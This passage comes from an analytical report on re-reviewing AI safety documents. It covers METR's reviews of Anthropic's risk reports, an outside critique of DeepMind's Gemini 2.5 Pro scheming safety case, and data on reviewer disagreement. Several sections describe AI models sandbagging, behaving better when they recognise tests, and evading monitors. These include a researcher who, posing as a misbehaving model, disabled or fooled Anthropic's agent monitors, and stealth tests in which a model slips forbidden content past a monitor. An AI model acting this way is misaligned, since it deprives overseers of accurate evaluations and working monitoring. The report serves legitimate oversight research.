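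The table counts METR's objections before and after Anthropic revised its text or, in the May review, promised to revise it. METR calls an objection "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion, and "critical" if it is likely to change that conclusion. None of the final reviews contains a critical objection.

| METR's review | Significant objections, before → after | Minor objections, before → after |
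|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | 6 → 3 | 17 → 9 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 8 → 6 | 15 → 9 |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 |

The first row understates the turnover, because some objections in the final 2025 review were new.

Anthropic dealt most easily with objections it could answer by rewriting. The eight that METR dropped in March 2026 were mostly about unstated reasoning or vague claims. Answering most of the remaining objections would have needed new experiments. One significant objection in 2025 was that models might behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic saw warning signs of this in two newer models while that first review was still under way, and in March 2026 the objection was part of METR's main disagreement with the company.

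Some objections changed what Anthropic did. Bowman and colleagues credit the pilot, including the work with both review teams, with changes to training meant to keep the models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. These changes probably matter more than the number of objections that disappeared from the text.

### The survey that METR examined twice

METR's two reviews in 2026 both covered the same survey of Anthropic employees, and the second found a mistake that the first had missed. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It relied mainly on this survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not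 automate AI research, because its older tests had become too easy for the model.

In March, METR objected that employees might feel pressure to change their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR rated this a minor issue and wrote that all five employees had switched to a negative answer. For the later review, Anthropic supplied the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

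The questionnaire had other weaknesses. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Participants read in the introduction that the survey would help determine whether the model crossed a safety threshold, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the coarse answer options a significant fault and the wording a minor one.

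This was an accidental re-review of one piece of evidence by the same organisation, and the result most likely differed because METR had fuller access the second time. In March METR was working from Anthropic's published description of the survey, where nobody could have found the miscount, so missing it should not count against METR's first review. Fuller access also helped Anthropic on one point, because METR read summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that those conversations had put strong pressure on the five employees.

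### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

The May review raises a problem for scoring reviewers by their verdicts. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

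So a re-reviewer has to judge both whether the system is safe enough and whether the document shows that it is. Suppose an internal reviewer approves a weak report about a harmless model. If the re-reviewer records only that the model is harmless, the approval will be counted as correct, even though the internal reviewer failed to notice that the report's argument didn't work.

Timing also affects the result. Anthropic published its Opus 4.6 sabotage report on February 10, 2026, and METR began its official review the next day. By the time it finished, METR knew that the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents, and it acknowledged that it would otherwise have been less confident. An internal reviewer working before release doesn't have that evidence. For a fair comparison, the re-reviewer would give one verdict based on the evidence available at the time of the first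 review and another that includes everything learned since.

Later evidence can also change how serious an objection looks. METR said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of its objections critical if the answers had not reassured it. If a programme counts only critical faults, a few uneventful months after release could reduce the number of faults that the first reviewer should have found.

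By the time METR published its May review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered. METR had also examined only one part of the report, so its findings don't show whether the rest was sound. It left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said that it lacked the expertise to judge how quickly AI might automate work in such fields.

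### Who can stop or demand a review

METR's formal right to publish became less secure in 2026. Anthropic could veto publication of both of that year's reviews of its reports, although METR could say publicly that a review was taking place. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor objection in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 had been trained, and cut nothing from the May review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future checks to cover only confidential information.

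METR got better terms for a separate project on several companies' internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication, but also that METR had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if they had been monitored too. This test is closer to re-performance than anything in the written reviews.

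Anthropic still has a good deal of choice over when it must have an outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for at least one outside reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" once the company's models reach a high threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates to roughly double its previous rate and automated research is a plausible cause. Even then, according to GovAI's description of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic itself judges whether it has redacted the report heavily enough to make a review mandatory.

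Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewer. This is a useful check because the company might otherwise pick a lenient reviewer, though it still proposes the candidates.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came with a review by a Claude model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal chat channels, documents and code. A model can read far more of this material than METR's small team could. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, and a flaw in Anthropic's training could affect both the reviewer and the models it reviews. Someone would need to test the reviewer on reports with known faults before treating its approval as evidence.

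The Anthropic speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* says METR has no financial relationship with the company, though METR still depends on it for access. In its May review, METR called the evidence for a central claim inadequate, which is some indication that this dependence has not kept it from criticizing Anthropic. Ziegler and Hubinger had a more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic employed them.

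### Outside checks involving OpenAI

In 2025, OpenAI also sought outside review of its safety work on gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Users could retrain the models to be harmful, so OpenAI did this first to see how dangerous they could become in biology and cybersecurity. It asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received a draft of OpenAI's paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the authors.

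The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten. These figures measure the developer's response and are only weak evidence of how good the reviewers were. The total of 22 also doesn't show how many recommendations came from more than one reviewer, which a capture-recapture estimate would need.

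That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's publicly available models. This is the closest AI developers have come to industry peer review, though each company examined the other's models, not its safety documents. Each also used its own tests. Repeating the tests in each other's system cards could have shown whether the original results were reliable.

Anthropic's side of the exercise shows how hard it is for one developer to test another's models fairly. Its scenarios were artificial, and it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results. Some of its test setups did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Even so, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, a result that went against its commercial interest. It was more critical of o4-mini and OpenAI's GPT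 models, which it found more willing to help with harmful requests. Someone with no stake in either company would have to repeat the tests to find out whether rivalry influenced the results, or whether each company went easy on the other because it was being tested too.

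## An outside team re-reviews Google DeepMind's safety case

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost nothing beyond published documents, whereas METR could question Anthropic's staff for weeks and read unpublished evidence. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues, who published the review in April 2026, do not record any comments from DeepMind. Because the team needed so little from the developer, a regulator or charity could do the same with any published safety case.

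### DeepMind's argument and tests

DeepMind published the safety case, which covered the model's use inside the company, in May 2025. DeepMind argued that harmful scheming requires both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness, and that the model lacked at least one of these.

DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. If a company oversees its AI at least as closely as its staff, the AI would have to be as stealthy as those few people to sabotage it. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus that a model needs at least a basic grasp of its circumstances.

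DeepMind tested stealth and situational awareness separately. In five stealth challenges, the model had to pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion. In one, it could resolve more customer support tickets by breaking the company's rules, as long as an overseer did not catch it. In most of the 11 situational awareness challenges, it had to notice and change something in its own setup that was holding it back.

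*Gemini 2.5* (2025), DeepMind's technical report on the model, gives results from 50 attempts at each challenge. The model never succeeded at eight of the 11 situational awareness challenges, and its best success rate on the others was 42 percent. It did better on the five stealth challenges. It succeeded about 44 and 35 percent of the time on two of them, which was similar to human performance, but did poorly on the other three.

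### How the team worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its scope, definitions and logic. To check the logic, two members each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work.

The team also drew its own diagram of the system that DeepMind might be using, with 11 parts including the model's memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. Barrett and colleagues say that DeepMind tested only one of these parts, the language model. That is slightly unfair, because DeepMind gave the model extra software to help it plan and reflect during the tests. But the tests did leave out most of what would surround the model in real use.

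Next, the team looked for routes to severe harm. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding assistant change settings on Google's servers, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and the new settings cause an outage that hits airlines and hospitals. The assistant could do this without stealth or situational awareness. But it isn't scheming, so the scenario counts only against the broadest wording of DeepMind's claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of the safety case covered only scheming.

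Finally, the team weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In them, the team criticised DeepMind's reliance on tests of behaviour, its trust in human oversight, and its lack of evidence about how it manages safety. For example, DeepMind did not show who could stop a deployment if commercial pressure grew.

Together, the six sets of notes from the separate first readings contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail, and it was already clear that the safety case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering spotted more problems. At the end of the project, the team reread these notes and found four significant doubts that it had not developed in six weeks of structured work. One was that DeepMind treated scheming ability as all or nothing,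 when a model might have it in part.

The structured work gave the team more evidence for its objections. The team went through the tests one at a time and found that nine of the 11 situational awareness challenges required the same insight, that the model had to edit a configuration file. It read the cited literature and found that a paper DeepMind had used to show the need for situational awareness also described failures that don't require it.

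Barrett and colleagues did not count how many objections came from each stage, and the same people worked on both stages, so this is not a proper test of the two methods. Still, a re-review programme might save money by having several experienced people read each document separately for a day or two, then adding structured work where they disagree or find something serious.

### Does severe harm take exceptional stealth?

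DeepMind's stealth requirement depends on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and put the most weight on two cases in which nobody was hiding anything. One was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. The other was an accident in August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million.

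Knight Capital is a weak example by the team's own standard. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the team defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the $1 billion threshold, while the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage is well above it.

DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. Companies make huge numbers of software changes and very few cost a billion dollars, so a saboteur would need skill to find one that does and get it through testing. But the change would then only have to look like an honest mistake, which takes much less than exceptional stealth.

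The team also mentions the French bank Société Générale, where a junior trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. This is a better example because the harm involved deliberate concealment.

The objection therefore succeeds against DeepMind's claim about how much stealth was necessary. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such harm, and DeepMind could repair the argument by relying on situational awareness alone. If scheming requires situational awareness and the model has too little of it, the necessary level of stealth no longer matters. *Gemini 2.5* already comes close to this position, since it attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness. But the argument would then depend entirely on the situational awareness tests, with no second line of defence.

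### How much the test results support

The team weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues reported their verdicts in words rather than numbers, because the probabilities would have been largely guesswork and the tests overlapped.

The overlap makes the evidence much weaker. Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each challenge as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would then favour the claim by 2¹¹, or about 2,000 to 1. The team thought there were only about three distinct tests, and three failures would favour it by 8 to 1.

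| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow claim | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks: **moderate support** | The model does not reliably notice and remove the obstacles in DeepMind's tasks: **moderate support** |
| Broad claim | The model lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use: **weak support** | The model lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use: **weak support** |

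The broad claims get less support because the model might do better outside the tests. Most of the situational awareness challenges took place in a single session, whereas a model with long-term memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks. An employee might also tell it what it needs to know. The team thought only two of the five stealth challenges provided much evidence. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would not detect it.

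These verdicts cover each ability separately, but DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either one. Weak evidence for each of two claims can add up to good evidence that at least one is true, provided the claims would be wrong for different reasons. Here both could easily be wrong for the same reason, since better supporting software could improve both abilities, and a model that deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging) could hide both.

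### Did the other objections succeed?

The sandbagging objection is hard to answer. DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro might have sandbagged, and Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for offering no proof that the model hadn't. There was no sign that it had, and a model that often failed to understand its situation seems unlikely to have recognised the tests and failed them on purpose. The objection will be more serious for more capable models.

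The team also argued that behavioural tests cannot provide enough assurance for a system that might cause severe harm. Safety-critical industries typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system without looking inside it. This is a reasonable argument for collecting other kinds of evidence, but any current AI safety case that relies mainly on behavioural tests would fail the same standard. A re-reviewer who applied that standard would count every approval as a mistake and could not tell good first reviewers from bad ones. The team said that the shortcomings reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind.

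Several objections also depend on what the document was for. The team judged it by the standards for a deployment decision but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research. Published documents support both readings. The model's official summary (its model card) cites the safety case, and *Gemini 2.5* uses the test results to conclude that the model had not reached DeepMind's risk threshold. But DeepMind's later safety framework, from September 2025, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

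The first public version of the model also came out in March 2025, two months before the safety case, though DeepMind may already have had the argument ready internally. The slow publication of safety information was itself contentious. Sixty British lawmakers later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

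If the document was research, its lack of a hazard log or numerical risk targets is hardly a fault. The stealth objection would still hold, because it concerns whether the argument is correct.

Many of the team's recommendations would prevent this kind of confusion. The team says developers should state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm it covers, describe the system and who will use it, and say what would make the case invalid. They should also let trusted reviewers see confidential evidence and, ideally, run their own tests. The team wants the company to be the named author, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues or be criticised by them.

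The team recommends that reviewers assess the risks and the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's own assessment. It also recommends that they try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the authors' bias towards their own conclusion. This is a good way to find faults, but it will probably also produce more false alarms.

### What the re-review can say about the first review

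Nobody outside DeepMind can calculate the first review's detection rate, because the first reviewers' findings are not public. DeepMind's internal reviewers may have missed every fault that the outside team found, or they may have raised them all and been overruled.

The nearest substitute is the list of doubts that DeepMind included in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues list 20 objections to the argument and mark 10 as ones DeepMind had already noted. Those 10 include the objections that an AI might act too fast for human oversight and that the human scores used for comparison came from very few people.

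That figure is probably too high as a measure of how well DeepMind checked its own work. The outside team had read DeepMind's list before writing its own, so it may have taken some of the shared objections from there. For the same reason, the two lists can't be used for a capture-recapture estimate of the faults both teams missed. DeepMind also did not resolve the doubts it noted. It judged that the safety case would hold in the near future anyway, without estimating the remaining risk.

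The 10 new objections are more useful. About half concern the system around the model, such as information in its instructions, access somebody gave it by mistake, or tools that let it combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. Faults concentrated in one area suggest a gap in expertise. DeepMind's authors specialized in AI models, while safety engineers learn to look at the whole system, so it makes sense that outsiders with that training would see different problems.

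The reviewers' training may also have made them stricter. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, and co-wrote guidance on how to lay out safety arguments. The team criticised DeepMind for departing from that guidance. For example, the guidance discourages arguments in which either of two claims is enough to support the conclusion, and the team wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. Showing both would make the conclusion safer, but an argument that needs only one is still logical.

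Six of the seven authors, including Bloomfield, were affiliated with the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. The taskforce also produced *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so its members have an interest in seeing AI companies adopt more formal checks. The seventh, Henry Papadatos, works for SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety frameworks, including DeepMind's. These interests are mainly intellectual and seem less worrying than a reviewer's hope of future work from DeepMind. But the re-review paper names no funder, so readers can't judge the team's financial independence.

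### The cost of re-reviewing a sample

Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks do 78 days of work. At an assumed $1,000 per day, one re-review would cost about $78,000, far below the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lightest audit.

| Safety documents re-reviewed | Working days | Cost at $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | $78,000 |
| 5 | 390 | $390,000 |
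| 10 | 780 | $780,000 |
| 59 | 4,602 | $4.6 million |

The last row shows the number of clean re-reviews needed to rule out a miss rate above 5 percent. A regulator would probably have the resources to do that many, if there were enough documents to review.

An experienced team might work faster, since some of these reviewers had never worked on a safety case and spent time learning the method. But the estimate doesn't include repeating any tests, holding a second round of discussion with the developer, or having someone settle disputes. It also leaves out the developer's own time, which would be considerable if the re-reviewers had access to confidential evidence.

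Speed may be a bigger problem than money. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover only the model's immediate successors over about four months, but the outside review appeared 11 months after the case. A late re-review can still measure how well the first reviewers did, but it can't stop a company from relying on a bad argument in the meantime.

Language models could make the reading much faster, and Anthropic has already used one to review a risk report. The objections from Barrett and colleagues could be a small test for such a reviewer. The organiser would give a model DeepMind's safety case without the outside review, count how many of the 20 objections it raised, and ask experts how many of its other objections were valid. The model's training data would have to predate April 2026, because a later model might have memorised the objections. A good score on one document would be weak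 evidence that the model could review others.

### Do independent graders agree?

Two groups publicly grade companies' safety frameworks. Their results give a rough idea of how far separate assessors agree when they read similar documents.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, averaged letter grades from a panel of experts, who could decide how much weight to give each factor. The institute issued new grades in July 2026. Five companies with published frameworks appear in all three sets of results.

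| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The SaferAI scores and the July grades rank the five companies similarly, putting nine of the 10 possible pairs in the same order. The exception is Meta and DeepMind, which are only one percentage point apart in SaferAI's scores but were a letter grade apart in December. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to model risks and monitor its systems after release, while DeepMind used more discretionary language. They also gave no credit for good research or testing that a company described elsewhere.

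This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two reviews had been independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and underlying evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel decided the grades. If SaferAI had overlooked an important passage, the panel might well have missed it too. The July panel also graded newer material, including a version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI had not assessed, so some differences may come from changes in the frameworks.

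Neither set of results shows how often individual graders disagree. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four parts and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then checked everything, and the group revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The institute keeps its panellists' individual grades confidential.

SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so someone could draw 100 at random and score them again from the original frameworks without looking at SaferAI's scores. The re-scorer should have no ties to the companies or to SaferAI. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and then ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but readers would need an independent score to tell whether it affected the result.

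## How much reviewers disagree when no money is at stake

Competent reviewers with no commercial interest disagree a great deal about the same document. When a re-reviewer finds serious faults that the first reviewer did not report, the cause may therefore be ordinary disagreement rather than carelessness or a conflict of interest. The people running a re-review programme need to know how much ordinary disagreement to expect before they can say that a first reviewer did badly.

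### Two committees judge the same papers

The largest tests come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. In 2014 and again in 2021, that year's organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The 2021 reviewers were unpaid and did not know who had written the papers or that another committee was judging the same ones.

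| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 26% | 23% |
| Split decisions expected if committees chose at random | 38% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent, yet each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The second rate is higher because it excludes the easy agreements to reject weak papers, and both committees rejected most of the 882. The committees made 401 acceptances (206 by one and 195 by the other), and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. They made 1,363 rejections, and the other committee accepted the paper in only 15 percent of those cases.

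Committees choosing at random would have rejected 77 percent of each other's accepted papers. The real committees did about a third better than chance on both measures, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35.

Reviewers would probably reject few safety documents. As with cervical smears, a re-reviewer might then overturn only a few percent of the first reviewer's approvals, even though the first reviewer had approved a large share of the documents that the re-reviewer rejected. A regulator should publish both figures, since a company defending its reviewer and a critic would each quote the one that helped their case.

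Some of the NeurIPS splits were only slight disagreements. Committees could mark a decision as one that might have gone the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the 2021 split rate from 23 to 16 percent. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and got answers about 99 of the 203 split papers. Members called the paper borderline in 48 percent of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and thought the other committee was right in 7 percent.

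Other splits were more serious, such as when one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous, so one panel's unanimity doesn't guarantee that a second panel would agree.

The 23 percent figure may also be a little low. It counts 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the split rate is 27 percent.

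### How many faults one reviewer finds

The NeurIPS committees' disagreements don't show who was right, because there was no answer key to check their decisions against. Medical journals have tested reviewers against known errors by planting the errors in papers and counting how many each reviewer reported.

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, three papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent. After the first paper, some reviewers had face-to-face training and others took a self-taught course, but neither made much difference. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes changes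 to scientific publishing, notes that trained reviewers at first found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, which compiles evidence on medical questions, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

In an earlier experiment, described in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), researchers planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number of weaknesses found. But reviewers who did not know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, according to *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, 1998). Knowing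 who wrote a document can apparently change a reviewer's verdict without changing how many weaknesses the reviewer finds.

These counts may slightly understate how well the reviewers did. One of them later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. A reviewer who stops early gets a low score despite reaching the right verdict. But this can't explain most of the missed errors. In Schroter and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. For example, fewer than 40 percent of the first group noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with more than 60 percent of the second.

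If each reviewer finds only about a third of the faults, two honest reviewers will often list quite different faults. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared real reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On average, a second human reviewer made only 26 percent of the criticisms the first had made. The second reviewer criticised the same part of the paper 44 percent of the time, so a looser rule for matching findings would have made the overlap look much larger. Some of the variety is deliberate, because journals like to pick reviewers with different expertise.

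### Two people read the same safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues came close to running a small re-review experiment. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, two of them separately read three published safety cases and noted every piece of faulty reasoning. They used two readers to find more fallacies rather than to measure agreement.

| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both |
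|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The readers later agreed that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken. If that objection is excluded, A found 8 of B's 26 fallacies and B found 8 of A's 27, or about 30 percent each. This is close to the figures from the journals, but it comes from one pair of readers and three documents. The readers were also not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and judged only the form of the arguments.

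The first row depends heavily on how one counts repeated faults. The same weak inference appears 15 times in the safety case. B marked every instance, while A marked only four. B therefore found slightly more faults than A if every marked instance counts. If the repeated inference counts as one fault, A found 12 faults and B found 4, with one in common. An organiser of re-reviews should tell reviewers in advance whether to list every instance of a fault, and should count repeated instances once.

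Reviewers also disagree about whether an objection is any good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses the scores that two safety experts gave to AI-written objections to two industrial safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The experts gave each objection 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it stated the flaw, where it occurred and why it mattered.

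Agreement was poor, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.44. Kappa was lowest for the reasons in the cruise control objections, where the two experts gave the same score 56 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent expected by chance. One expert gave full marks to 55 of the 75 objections and the other to 50, so their averages were similar, and an organiser who compared only the averages would have missed the disagreement.

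Disagreement between reviewers is a problem for the neutral referee who decides which of a re-reviewer's findings are real, because a different referee might decide differently. Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists rate the same criticisms of papers. The pairs agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on how significant it was. A programme that counts only serious faults needs at least two referees and a written definition of "serious".

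### Is judging against a standard easier?

A conference has limited places, so a committee may reject a sound paper because others are more exciting. A safety reviewer can approve every document that meets the standard and doesn't have to judge originality. Reviewers of safety documents might therefore agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did.

The 2021 organisers had a rule that gives some support to this idea. If only one committee accepted a paper, the conference accepted it unless the other committee had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The organisers rejected only four of the 203 split papers for this reason, and in two more the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most splits were evidently about whether a paper was good enough to accept.

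Cortes and Lawrence also found that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to how often other researchers later cited them. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more often. Citations are a crude measure of quality. Still, recognising weak documents seems to be the easier task, and it is mainly what a safety reviewer needs to do.

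However, the NeurIPS reviewers agreed even less when deciding whether to flag papers for ethical concerns, although this involved no competition for places. Among the 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers reviewers should flag. Removing the limit on places does little to improve agreement if the standard is vague, and "safe enough" can be very vague. DeepMind's safety case, for example, did not define severe harm.

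Even industries with long experience of safety cases don't have a single checklist for reviewing them. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one practitioner said reviewers used different checklists, built from their own experience and the literature.

A shared checklist can help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each used an online tool to check one paper on nine items, such as whether the authors had changed the trial's main outcome. They judged 6.4 items correctly on average, compared with 5.0 for the journals' ordinary reviewers and 4.5 expected from random guessing.

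Most of these items are for checking whether a paper reports something it should. Reviewers could use a similar checklist to check whether a safety document defines severe harm or names the model version. It is harder to write an item that would have led a reviewer to think of the CrowdStrike outage as an objection to DeepMind's argument. A written standard will probably improve agreement about what is missing more than agreement about whether the reasoning is sound.

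### When disagreement becomes evidence against a reviewer

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much three factors contributed to the variance (a measure of spread) of NeurIPS reviewers' scores. Quality that all reviewers could recognise contributed 1.28, each reviewer's general harshness or leniency contributed 0.24, and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper contributed 1.27.

When two reviewers score the same paper, its quality cancels out of the gap between their scores. General harshness explains only 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 1.27), or 16 percent, of the variance in that gap. The rest is opinion about that paper, so a single gap is weak evidence of how harsh either reviewer is. If the same two people score ten papers, their opinions of individual papers partly cancel out, the 1.27 shrinks to 0.127, and harshness explains 65 percent of the variance in the average gap. Safety reviewers may have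 different variances, but the same logic applies.

The direction of the disagreements can also suggest whether one reviewer is more lenient than the other. In the 2021 experiment, one committee was more lenient in 107 disagreements and the other in 96, as one would expect when members are assigned at random. Suppose a first reviewer and a re-reviewer disagreed on ten safety documents, and the first reviewer was more lenient on nine. If the two were equally strict, the first reviewer would be more lenient on nine or more of the ten only about 1 percent of the time.

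Even when one reviewer finds many more faults than the other, the difference alone does not show why. The re-reviewer may be too strict, or one of the two may be more skilled. In the case about flying aircraft closer together, A found 11 faults that B missed and B found three that A missed, counting the repeated inference once. Neither reader had an obvious commercial reason to hold back. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety of faults because A had more experience with logic and argumentation.

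A regulator could measure ordinary disagreement directly by giving each sampled document to two re-reviewers who have no stake in the developer, though this would roughly double the cost of re-reviewing. If each re-reviewer finds 30 percent of the serious faults the other lists, and the first reviewer also found about 30 percent of the faults on each list, the first reviewer did no worse than they did. If the first reviewer found only 10 percent across many documents, something is probably wrong with the first reviews.

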